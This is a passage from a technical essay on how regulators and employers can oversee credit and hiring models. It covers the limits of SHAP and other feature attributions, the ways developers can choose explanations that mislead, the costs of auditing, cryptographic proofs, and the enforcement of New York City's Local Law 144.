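A regulator who wanted to use such a summary would probably have to rely on tools that lenders already buy. FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests new technologies for the financial sector, studied these tools with two of the same economists. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) updates their research, first published in April 2022. The team built a range of underwriting models and ran tools from seven companies on them (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI), along with several open-source tools.

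FinRegLab (2022) presented the study as a test of two uses for the tools. The first was helping lenders in the United States write the notices that must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. The second was helping lenders comply with the laws against discrimination in lending. One test, of consistency, checked whether different tools gave the same answer to the same question about the same model. Disagreement would suggest that a lender's choice of tool affects what a regulator sees. Agreement is less informative, because two tools designed to describe a model's average behaviour could agree perfectly and both leave out the variables behind a group difference.

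The team also compared traditional ways of managing discrimination risk with automated ones. The workshop paper *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, which draws on the 2022 study, reports that tools that automatically search for a range of less discriminatory models can improve measures of fairness. Such a tool proposes alternatives to the lender's model, which the lender can compare by accuracy and by the size of the group difference. The tool must be able to measure that difference, but it doesn't need to identify which variables cause it. A regulator could ask to see all the models the search produced, along with the lender's reasons for choosing one. She could then see how much accuracy the lender would have lost by choosing a model with a smaller group difference, which a summary of the chosen model alone could not show.

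## What feature attributions let an overseer infer

A lender that must give rejected applicants the main reasons for its decision can take them from feature attributions such as SHAP values, which assign each input variable a share of the difference between an applicant's score and the average. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two inferences people may draw from these attributions are unsafe unless they know more about the model. An applicant who sees a large negative attribution for income will probably conclude that earning more would help, and a regulator who sees that a variable's attribution is close to zero may conclude that the lender ignores it. The paper cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers made the second inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect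 on the trials' survival results.

### Completeness and linearity

The proof needs only two properties of the attribution method. A method is complete if a case's attributions add up to the difference between its score and the average score over a baseline $\mu$, the set of cases one compares it with:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-E_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)].$$

The baseline might contain all past applicants or a single artificial one. A method is linear if it treats the parts of an additive model separately. Suppose the model computes one number from each variable and adds them up, so that $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$. Each variable must then get the attribution it would get if its own part were the whole model. For such models, the two properties together determine every attribution:

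$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-E[f_j(X_j)].$$

Even in a linear model, the sign of an attribution is easy to misread. Suppose the hiring manager gives résumé gaps a weight of −0.2, without his interaction term, and the baseline is all applicants, 30 percent of whom have a gap. An applicant without a gap gets an attribution of −0.2 × (0 − 0.3) = +0.06 for the gap variable, although having a gap would lower her score. The employer can recover the weight by dividing 0.06 by −0.3, but only because she knows that a linear model has the same slope everywhere.

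Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks and other models without sudden jumps, is complete and linear, like SHAP. It moves in a straight line from a baseline case to the actual one and measures how steeply the score changes with each variable along the way. A variable's attribution is its average slope times its change from the baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues formally that the usual requirements tend to produce similar attributions, so switching to another method of this type may not help much.

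### How opposite behaviours can share an attribution

A hypothetical applicant earns $50,000. Half of the comparison applicants earn $30,000 and half earn $70,000. The table shows the score at each income under two invented models that use only income.

| Income | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| $45,000 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| $50,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| $55,000 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
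| $70,000 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Under both models the applicant scores 0.60 and the comparison applicants average 0.50, so income gets an attribution of +0.10. A $5,000 raise would increase her score by 0.05 under Model C and reduce it by 0.05 under Model D.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can always build such pairs, because for any behaviour near the case and any attribution, some model has both. One constructs it by keeping the chosen behaviour near the case and changing the model's scores further away until the average score over the baseline has the value that completeness requires. The same method gives models that behave identically near the case but have different attributions. If Model C kept its scores from $45,000 to $55,000 but averaged 0.70 at the two outer incomes, income would get −0.10 instead of +0.10.

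### The impossibility theorem

Suppose the regulator wants to know whether the score rises or falls with income near this applicant. She sees the attributions and may use any rule to turn them into an answer, including one that involves a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues judge her rule by two numbers. Specificity is the probability that she answers "rises" when the score does rise, and sensitivity is the probability that she answers "falls" when it does fall. Each is the lowest such probability over all the models in question, because she doesn't know which one the lender has. Their theorem is that, for any complete and linear method,

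$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

The two models in the table show why. Let $h$ be the probability that she answers "falls" when she sees +0.10. She is right about Model C with probability $1-h$ and about Model D with probability $h$, so her specificity is at most $1-h$ and her sensitivity is at most $h$. If she always reads a positive attribution as "rises", she is never right about Model D. Tossing a coin without looking at the attributions gives 0.5 for both measures, and no rule based on attributions can guarantee a higher sum.

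The theorem requires the baseline to include some cases outside the neighbourhood she asks about. It also requires a class of models that includes functions made of straight pieces, which neural networks of ordinary size can represent. The variable must take more than a few values, so the theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no facts such as a résumé gap. It also doesn't directly cover boosted trees, whose scores change in steps.

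### A wrong sign in a very simple model

Opposite behaviour doesn't require an elaborate model. Let $x$ measure an applicant's income relative to the average, in some convenient unit, and let the score be $f(x)=2x^2-x$. The applicant is at $x=1$ and scores 1. The baseline consists of +0.9 and −0.9, equally likely, where the scores are 0.72 and 2.52. Their average is 1.62, so completeness gives an attribution of

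$$1-1.62=-0.62.$$

Yet the slope at $x=1$ is $4x-1=3$. If the applicant's income rises to 1.1, her score rises from 1 to 1.32.

The attribution of −0.62 correctly measures how far the applicant scores below the comparison cases. But it compares her with other people, so it would be a mistake to read it as a prediction of what would happen if she herself changed.

This example belongs to a family of scores, $ax^2-x$, that Bilodeau and colleagues study. With the baseline above, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs whenever $a$ lies between 0.5 and about 5.3. If $a$ follows a standard normal distribution, this happens about 31 percent of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the error rate also exceeds 25 percent for a range of baselines and for higher powers of $x$. These models are too simple for the main theorem to apply, so they are evidence that the problem doesn't depend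 on contrived worst cases.

### Experiments on trained networks

Training on real data might still tend to produce models whose attributions are easy to read. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues tested five attribution methods on neural networks trained on eight standard datasets. Five of the datasets are tables about wine origins, credit approvals, chess outcomes, protein locations in bacteria and abalone ages. The other three contain small images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and chose 20 test cases.

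To establish the right answers, Bilodeau and colleagues made 20 copies of a case and moved one feature by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction. One task was recourse, which means telling someone how to get a better result. For this, the attribution had to indicate whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the network's output on average. The other task was to find spurious features, which a model ought to ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. For this, the attribution had to indicate whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. The researchers tried 40 cut-offs for turning attributions into answers, so a badly chosen cut-off can't explain a poor result.

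SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline with every feature at its minimum generally did better than one with every feature at zero, but both often did about as well as guessing, and a user couldn't have known in advance which to choose.

The other three methods use only the model's behaviour around the case and are not complete. The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature. SmoothGrad averages that slope over many slightly altered copies of the case, and LIME fits a weighted sum to such copies. On the tables, these methods sometimes did much better than guessing. On the images, all five methods did about as badly as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables can be quite simple, so the slope at a case is more informative about the surrounding area.

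The comparison favours the three local methods, because both tasks concern small changes to one feature. The image results are also less relevant to an overseer than the results on tables, because each feature was a single pixel and few people need to know whether one pixel should be brighter. Since SHAP is slow on images, Bilodeau and colleagues approximated it by blocking out groups of pixels, which reveals little about any single pixel. The results on credit approvals and the other tables are harder to dismiss, though all the models were neural networks and the curves were published without summary numbers.

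### Height, slope and interactions

Enouen and Liu (2025) reply in *InstaSHAP* that a SHAP value measures the height of the score relative to an average, whereas a gradient measures its slope. They call gradient-like tests of SHAP "ill-posed" and argue that someone interested in the slope should compute the attribution at several values of the variable. In the example above, the attribution is −0.62 at $x=1$ and −0.30 at $x=1.1$, rising exactly as the score does. This is a fair defence of SHAP, but it doesn't help an applicant who receives a single number. An overseer who can run the model on altered cases to compute more attributions can also read the change directly from the scores.

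Enouen and Liu think the real weakness of SHAP is how it handles interactions, whose effect it splits equally among the variables involved. Under the hiring manager's full score, a gap lowers a graduate's score by 0.15 and anyone else's by 0.25. The gap's attribution falls by 0.175 for a graduate and 0.225 for others, because half of the interaction is counted in the degree's attribution. Enouen and Liu prove that attributions computed over each variable's whole range can answer every question about a model only if its variables don't interact.

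They therefore propose training an additive model on the same data and distrusting SHAP if that model can't match the complex one. On bicycle hire data, an additive model left 17.4 percent of the variation unexplained, against 6.6 percent for a neural network. The combination of hour and working day matters a lot in that data, because people travel at different times on weekends. On photographs of 200 bird species, a restricted additive network identified 33 percent correctly, and an ordinary network identified 65 percent.

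The lender in the credit study would come close to passing this test, because the linear formula with all 518 variables is additive and predicts nearly as well as the boosted trees. But passing is weaker evidence than failing. Enouen and Liu show that when variables are correlated, even a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations is not guaranteed to work for some additive models. Credit variables are highly correlated, so a regulator should still look further after a pass.

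### What an attribution rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study how much an attribution adds to what an overseer already knows. The overseer starts with a class of functions the model might belong to and learns the model's score for one case. Some functions in the class fit that score, and fewer also fit the attributions. The attributions count as informative if this smaller set is less complex than the set that fits the score alone. To measure a set's complexity, Günther and colleagues give random labels to a sample of cases and check how closely the best function in the set can match them.

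By this standard, SHAP values are not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend on the average score and on the scores of cases that share at least one exact value with her, such as her income. A deep tree can isolate each remaining case in its own tiny region and give it any score. So the attributions let the regulator rule out some trees, but the trees that are left can score any sample of other applicants in as many ways as before.

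The same holds for additive models whose parts are deep trees, even though SHAP describes those parts correctly. SHAP gives the exact height of the income curve at the applicant's income, but the curve could have any height at an income one dollar higher. SHAP becomes informative for single trees of limited depth, given a large enough sample. A regulator can't rely on this for boosted trees, even if each tree makes only one split, because without a limit on the number of trees, their sum can match any step-shaped curve in each variable.

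Gradients are also not informative about differentiable functions in general, because a function can change direction just beyond the point where its slope is measured. Capping the slope alone doesn't fix this, but also capping how fast the slope changes does. The good results for gradients in the experiments therefore probably depended on the networks being smooth.

Like the impossibility theorem, these results cover every function in a class, including many that training would never produce. An overseer who knows that a lender's curves are smooth can narrow the class. But an attribution alone contains no evidence of smoothness, so she has to get that evidence elsewhere.

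### Adding the missing information

One solution is to report how far beyond the explained case an explanation holds. Günther and colleagues prove that, for functions with a capped slope, a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a region around the case and a limit on how much the gradient varies within that region. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a document for people without technical training, in which the model's provider must state which conclusions the reader may draw.

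Their loan example uses a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would reverse the decision. A decision tree trained on German credit data rejects an applicant who has no savings, and the explanation suggests saving 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that saving more would also work, provided the applicant does not open a checking account. Changes in housing or other credits would not affect this advice, but a new job or another dependant might. A second card, for SHAP values in medical diagnosis, reports how stable the values are and whether interactions are weak enough for the values to be useful.

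Such a card would let the regulator tell Model C from Model D, because the provider would have to state what happens at $55,000. The statement about the region is the useful part, and the attribution adds little to it. The provider also has to examine the model closely enough to make that statement accurately. Günther and colleagues argue that cards could help providers comply with the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. In their 2025 paper, they find it hard to imagine that single-case explanations in their current form would be adequate.

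### Attributions across equally accurate models

Overseers may also want to compare attributions over time, for instance after a lender retrains its model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between models that predict equally well. Attributions differed substantially between trees, linear formulas and neural networks, even in an experiment that removed random variation in training. Neural networks also disagreed with one another, which the paper's theory doesn't explain. Differing attributions can each be correct, since two models can predict equally well and work differently, so a regulator shouldn't treat an attribution as a fact about what makes borrowers risky.

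Rankings of variables have a related problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when variables overlap strongly, no ranking can order every variable while being both faithful to each model and stable across equally good models. For example, one version of the lender's model might rely on the first of the two nearly identical premium card flags in the credit files, and the next version on the second, with practically the same scores. A faithful ranking would swap the flags, and a regulator might mistake the swap for a change in policy. Averaging attributions over many models avoids this by leaving the two flags tied.

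### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that an overseer first define her question and then answer it by running the model. She could tell Model C from Model D with one query by changing the applicant's income from $50,000 to $55,000, leaving everything else unchanged and comparing the scores.

Broader questions take more queries. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether any combination of changes to ten variables, each by up to 5 percent, can raise the output by at least one percentage point. She needs a limit on how fast the output can change, or it might spike between the points she tries. If a 1 percent change in the variables can move the output by at most one percentage point, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 random queries would detect such a rise with more than 90 percent probability. The queries would never produce a false alarm.

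That estimate assumes that the rise isn't at the edge of the permitted range, where random queries are less likely to hit it. Evenly spaced queries avoid this problem. Three values for each of the ten variables give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, and one of them is always close enough to a rise of that size to reveal it. The number of queries the regulator needs grows from three for one variable to about 3.5 billion for 20. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case for anyone who knows only the speed limit.

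Boosted trees have no limit on how fast their scores can change, because the scores jump. But if the regulator has a copy of the trees, she can list the values at which they split on income. The score can change only at those values, so one query in each of the intervals they separate shows that applicant's score at every income.

A direct query that changes one entry also may not show how a real change in an applicant's circumstances would affect her score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against reading attributions as causal effects, since most methods compute associations relative to a chosen set of cases. A query shows how the score responds to a different income entry. But an applicant who gets a better job may also move house, open new accounts and lose her long record with an employer, so her actual score may change by a different amount. The overseer would have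 to alter those entries too, and so would need to know which entries usually change together.

### Queries and linear projections

A linear projection is no better than an attribution for predicting how one person's score would respond to a change in a feature. For $f(x)=2x^2-x$ and the baseline of ±0.9, projecting the score onto $x$ gives a weight of −1, although the slope at $x=1$ is +3. The weight exactly describes how average scores differ between the two baseline groups, whatever the model, but that is a narrower question than how the model responds to a change.

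The two questions can have different answers even for a whole population. In the hiring example, 60 percent of applicants without a degree have a résumé gap, compared with 30 percent of graduates. The projection of the manager's scores onto the degree has a weight of 0.60 − 0.325 = 0.275. If the employer instead runs the model on each applicant with and without a degree, leaving the gap as it is, the average difference is 0.215 (assuming that half of the applicants are graduates). The remaining 0.06 arises because gaps are more common among applicants without a degree. The 0.275 figure is the relevant one for an employer worried about unequal results, while 0.215 measures how much the manager rewards the degree itself.

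Projections are better suited to setting rules, because fixing a coefficient lets the employer control the average relationship she asked about, while fixing one applicant's attribution does not. If she required the attribution for income in Model C to be −0.10, the lender could comply by raising the scores at $30,000 and $70,000 without changing the score of the applicant at $50,000.

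## When the developer supplies the summary

A rule about a summary constrains a developer only if the summary is true and describes the model he uses. Proposition 1, which gives the overseer full control of the coefficients she demands, assumes both. In practice, the developer often prepares the summary because he has the model and the data. He may also know what the overseer hopes to see.

Suppose the employer will accept any score whose weight on résumé gaps is no lower than −0.15, and she leaves the summary to the hiring manager, whose score has a weight of −0.2. If he may pick the explainer, he can send her a ranking of variables by importance, which shows no weights. If he may pick the reference data, he can run the regression on graduates alone. A gap lowers a graduate's score by 0.15 and anyone else's by 0.25, so that regression gives a weight of −0.15, which she would accept. If he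 runs the computation, she has to trust his arithmetic. Even a correct summary doesn't help her if he scores applicants with a different model.

The manager can mislead the employer without being dishonest. If he mostly hires graduates, he could defend the sample of graduates in good faith, and she would have trouble proving him wrong.

### Why explanations leave room to choose

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this freedom makes explanations unsuitable for holding a provider to account. They study methods that explain single decisions, such as SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations, on tabular data. Their criticism concerns adversarial settings, such as when a bank rejects a loan application and the applicant wants to contest the decision. The bank expects her to use the explanation against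 it, so it gains from giving her one she can't challenge. They exempt cooperative settings, in which everyone involved wants the same thing, such as debugging, scientific research, or a company developing a skin cancer tool with the doctors who will use it.

In the cooperative setting, which resembles a covariate shift, a vendor has little reason to mislead a hospital about his scores. The hiring manager has a reason to mislead the employer, and this adversarial setting resembles a model shift.

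Explanations are underdetermined, meaning the facts about a model don't settle which explanation of a decision is correct. There is no single true reason why a complicated function rejects an applicant. One can measure how much the score changes when her data change slightly, compare her with other applicants, or look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. These methods are all sensible, but they can point to different variables. Bordt and colleagues compare the problem to clustering, in which a program sorts cases into groups and nobody has a correct grouping to check the result against. Tests can rule out absurd explanations, such as one that doesn't depend on the model, but they can't settle the choice among the sensible ones.

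Bordt and colleagues show how far explanations can diverge by applying four methods to one prediction for one person. The model, a set of boosted trees, predicts income from 12 variables. SHAP gave a large share of the importance to the first variable, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest share to the ninth. Even a single method can leave many explanations to choose from. On German credit data with 20 variables, they report more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. A bank that has to give the applicant only one can avoid any that mention a variable it would rather not discuss.

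The reference data can matter as much as the method. In an invented example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues computed SHAP values twice for the same person and model, comparing the person first with their own group and then with everyone. Almost all of the attribution moved from one variable to the other.

The developer can also influence the explanation by choosing the model, since models that predict equally well can have different attributions. Counterfactual explanations also depend on the model. For a typical person in the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for boosted trees also worked for a linear model. On breast cancer data, the SHAP values of a model with 96 percent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels. Someone who read only the attributions might not notice that the second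 model had learned nothing about cancer.

These are illustrations on small standard datasets, often with one case per chart. They show that a provider can choose between explanations, but don't measure how often he could find one that suits him. In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report that researchers have produced reassuring explanations of models that discriminate.

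Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that explanation methods disagree partly because they measure different things. A law that only demands "an explanation" therefore lets the provider choose both the question and the answer. An overseer can take back most of that choice by asking for something specific. Once the employer has named the variables and the population, a linear projection of a given model has one correct value, and she can set a condition on that value without a theory of the model's true reasons.

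A long relationship can also give the provider a reason to tell the truth, because a false explanation may reduce the recipient's trust later. Bordt and colleagues point out that this works only if the recipient can test what the provider says. A bank regulator who examines the same lender every year might be able to test its explanations, but a rejected applicant who deals with the lender once cannot.

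### The cost of checking explanations

Rejected applicants might try to test a lender's explanations by pooling their applications with the decisions and reasons they received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases such a group would need.

They treat an explanation as a region around the applicant, together with a simple rule meant to reproduce the model's decisions inside that region. For example, a lender might say that it rejects everyone with an income below $30,000 and an unpaid collection. The region is everyone who fits this description, and the rule is "reject". The group can check the explanation by looking up other applicants who fit and counting how many got a loan. An explanation fails if its rule is wrong for more than a chosen share of the people in its region, and the group wants to know how many of the lender's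 explanations fail.

The check needs other people in the region. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest region, and let $\varepsilon$ be the larger of two margins of error that the auditor tolerates. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditor there are a model and a set of explanations that will mislead her with a probability of at least one third, if she has no more than

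$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

cases, where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the number she needs grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$. They also describe an auditing method for which a number of that order is enough.

If every region covers one applicant in a thousand, a sample of 60,000 people puts about 60 in each, which is enough for a rough check. But if each region covers one in a million, most regions would contain nobody but the applicant herself, even with the 300,000 cardholders in the credit study.

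The region an explanation covers can shrink very quickly as the number of variables grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a population that lies on three nested spheres, and a model that accepts everyone on the inner and outer spheres and rejects everyone on the middle one. They try to explain a decision on the outer sphere with a linear rule that applies within some distance of the case. With $d$ variables, the rule either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, which is about one person in 1.2 billion when there are 20 variables.

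The spheres are a deliberate worst case, and the paper doesn't measure regions for real credit or hiring models. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that one method, Anchors, can give checkable explanations for tables with few variables. Anchors describes a range of values for each variable within which the decision stays mostly the same. Their results don't cover SHAP, because a SHAP value doesn't specify a region where it can be tested. They also warn that an explanation that passes the check hasn't yet earned trust, since it can match the decisions around a case and still mislead in some other way.

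They conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that a model's explanations are trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. The bound applies to an auditor who sees only a random sample of cases. An auditor who can submit her own applications can put as many as she likes into a small region, but she has to know which are realistic.

An overseer can also ask for a summary that is easier to check. A linear projection describes the whole population, so every case in a sample helps test it. The employer could estimate the manager's weight on gaps to within about 0.02 from the scores of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants. That would be precise enough to tell −0.2 from −0.05, provided that he gave her the scores he really uses.

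### When one query is enough

Some explanations make an audit much less work if the auditor knows what kind of model she is auditing. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who sends cases to the developer and gets back a decision and an explanation for each. She wants to know whether the model is sensitive to one feature, such as an applicant's postcode, meaning that changing that feature alone would reverse at least one decision.

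Without explanations, she can send pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode and look for a pair that gets different decisions. If one pair in a thousand does, she needs about 3,000 pairs for a 95 percent chance of finding one.

For a linear classifier, one counterfactual explanation is enough to show whether the model uses a particular feature. Such a model adds up weighted features and approves the applicant if the total reaches a threshold. The explanation gives the closest case with the opposite decision, which differs from the applicant's in each feature in proportion to that feature's weight. Suppose the weights are 0.6 on income, 0.8 on savings and 0 on the postcode, with all three on a common numerical scale, and an applicant's total is 1 below the threshold. The closest approved case has 0.6 more income, 0.8 more savings and the same postcode. If the postcode had any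 weight, it would differ too. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem for attributions, which concerns a much richer class of models.

The auditor also learns the ratio of the weights, so she can see that savings count for a third more than income. But she has to know that the model is linear. If the model is nonlinear, the closest approved case shows only what matters at one point on the boundary. The explanation must also be the closest of all approved cases. Lenders may prefer to suggest only changes that an applicant can make, and if a lender never suggests moving house, an unchanged postcode doesn't show that the model ignores postcodes.

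Other explanations help less reliably. In the worst case, an Anchors explanation gives the auditor no information beyond the decision, although in an experiment with income data, typical ones cut the number of queries needed to learn a linear model by more than half. For a decision tree, the developer can report the path of questions that led to a decision. The auditor then changes one answer on the path to explore another branch, and repeats this until the feature they are looking for turns up. Yadav and colleagues ran this procedure 1,000 times on each of several trees. The target feature was sex in the income and credit data, and type of wilderness area in the forest data.

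| Tree | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, depth 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Income, depth 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover, depth 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, depth 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, depth 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

Every tree in the experiment used the feature, so the averages measure how quickly an auditor finds a problem that exists. To confirm that a tree ignores the feature, she may have to explore the whole tree, which takes on the order of one query per node.

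All of these results assume truthful answers. If every decision and explanation comes from a different model than the one being audited, the auditor cannot detect this by asking more questions. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the developer could give the model to a trusted third party, who would answer for the developer.

The auditor is better off if she can rely on the decisions she is given and doubts only the explanations, for instance because she already has some real decisions to check them against. She can then test a counterfactual explanation by asking for the decision on the suggested case and on random cases closer to the applicant. If one of the closer cases also reverses the decision, the explanation was wrong. The search may miss such a case, and for some kinds of model, proving that none exists is computationally hard.

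Checking explanations can take more samples than testing the decisions directly. Yadav and colleagues use a standard bound that requires about 18,000 samples to verify what share of an Anchors region gets the same decision, to within one percentage point and with 95 percent confidence. If changing the feature alters the decision in one pair out of a hundred, about 300 random pairs would reveal this without any explanations. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise an auditor who expects lies to skip the Anchors explanations and test the decisions.

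### What each remedy assumes

Fixing the explainer in advance prevents the developer from choosing its method and settings. The overseer has to know which summary would show the divergence. The developer must also be unable to change that summary without changing something she cares about. A projection onto résumé gaps meets this requirement, but one applicant's attribution does not.

If the employer supplies the reference data, the manager can't pick a convenient sample, but the data must resemble the real applicants. If 80 percent of the sample were graduates instead of half, the manager's weight on gaps would be −0.17 instead of −0.20. The employer must also be sure that the manager won't recognise the test cases and score them differently.

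Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with direct access to a model has little need for explanations of single decisions. To confirm that an explanation has anything to do with the model, she must be able to run the model on cases she chooses. With that access, she can look for discrimination in the decisions themselves, using her own reference data. If she also has the source code and training data, she can confirm that the developer ran the explanation method properly, but she still has no standard for a correct explanation. Bordt and colleagues accept that her tests may resemble some explanation methods, but they care that she designs and runs the tests herself.

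Access helps the employer only if the model she examines is the one in use. She could take a random sample of past applicants, ask them what decision they received, and run their applications through the model she was given. If the model's decisions differ from the ones applicants received in 1 percent of cases, a sample of 300 would give her a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mismatch. She would need accurate copies of the original applications, and the record of decisions would have to come from a source the manager doesn't control.

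Cryptography offers a way to check a computation without seeing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines two standard tools for a bank that wants to keep its model secret. The first is a commitment, a short string the bank publishes that reveals nothing about the model's weights but ties the bank to them, so it can't switch models between applicants or after an audit. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a customer that a statement about the committed weights is true without revealing them. With each decision, the bank sends a LIME explanation and a proof that it computed the explanation correctly from the committed model.

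LIME relies on altered copies of the applicant's case, and a bank that could choose these copies could influence the result. To prevent this, the bank commits to a secret random number beforehand, the customer sends another with the application, and the sum of the two determines the copies. The proof shows only that the reported weights fit almost as well as the best possible ones, which takes less computation than repeating LIME's search for the best-fitting weights.

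In tests on a server with 64 processors, a proof took the bank at most about a minute and a half to produce and the customer about 0.12 seconds to verify. The models were very small. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, the random forests had five or six trees, and no model used more than 23 input variables. The proof software required rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places, which lowered their accuracy by about 1 percent. LIME reveals little about applicants far from the borderline, because all the altered copies of their case get the same decision. A variant that first finds the nearest case with the opposite decision avoids this problem, but it raised the average proof time from 1.17 to 4.85 minutes.

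A valid proof shows that the bank followed the agreed method on the committed model. The bank could still have trained the model so that correct explanations look innocent, and Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this would take a proof of the training process as well. The explanation also has all of LIME's usual limits. An overseer who knows of a better summary could ask for a proof of that instead, since other researchers have already built proofs of the accuracy and fairness of confidential models. She would still have to choose the summary and obtain suitable test data.

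### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish a summary of the software they use to select staff. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if it has undergone a bias audit within the past year. The employer must publish information about the audit and notify job candidates or employees about the tool. Employers commission the audits, but the auditor must be independent.

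The main number in the published summary is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines it as the rate at which a tool selects people of one race or gender, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. In the hiring example, the manager invites only graduates without a gap, who are 35 percent of applicants and mostly men. He invites 45.5 percent of the men and 24.5 percent of the women, so the ratio for women is 0.54. With the employer's preferred scores and the same cut-off, he would invite half of each group, and the ratio would be 1.

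This summary suits an overseer who worries about group differences because it measures the difference directly and describes decisions instead of scores. The city also sets the formula, so a manager can't replace it with a ranking of variables.

But the law does not require any particular number. In the delegation game, the overseer restrains the developer by refusing some summaries, whereas the city accepts them all. The manager can publish 0.54 and keep using the tool. Under city guidance, employers need not act on the outcome of an audit, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. They may still face consequences under state law. In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to recognise expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect, even if nobody intended to discriminate. An employer whose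 tool has such an effect may have to show that the tool is related to the job and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory practice would do.

A low ratio could therefore help a rejected applicant sue, which gives employers with the worst results a reason not to publish. They can easily avoid publishing, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

The law also leaves open much of what an auditor has to do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules don't settle how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process. A tool that recommends men and women at equal rates has an impact ratio of 1, even if recruiters then interview mostly the men. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), both of the auditing company Eticas, collected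 audits published under the law and built software to produce such audits. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, lists the data requirements, the reliability of the data and the impact ratio itself among the areas that need attention.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of only 19 audits in the first six months. One employer may have several audits because it uses several tools, so the count doesn't show how many employers complied. No one knows how many should have complied either, because an employer that publishes nothing may have broken the law or may have decided that the law doesn't apply to it.

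The State Comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. According to RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the department had found one. The 17 instances are unproven, but the gap between the counts suggests that the city often couldn't tell whether employers had met even the law's basic requirements.

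DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised improvements. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget and staff, and that algorithmic decisions are an early focus of its new commissioner. With more staff, the department could check some of the published ratios itself. If it had the decisions on 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, half of them women, it could place the manager's ratio between about 0.45 and 0.65, which is precise enough to show that a published ratio of 1 was false.

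## Testing whether a summary helps the overseer

A published summary can be true without helping anyone oversee a model. Researchers test explanations in three main ways. Fidelity tests measure how closely an explanation matches the model. Surveys measure how well people think they understand the model, or how much they trust it. Decision tests compare the choices people make with and without an explanation. An overseer needs evidence from decision tests, because a summary can do well on the other two and still be useless to her.

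The projection of the hiring manager's scores onto the degree is one such summary. It fits his scores better than the projection onto résumé gaps does, but it is the same whether his weight on gaps is −0.2 or −0.05.

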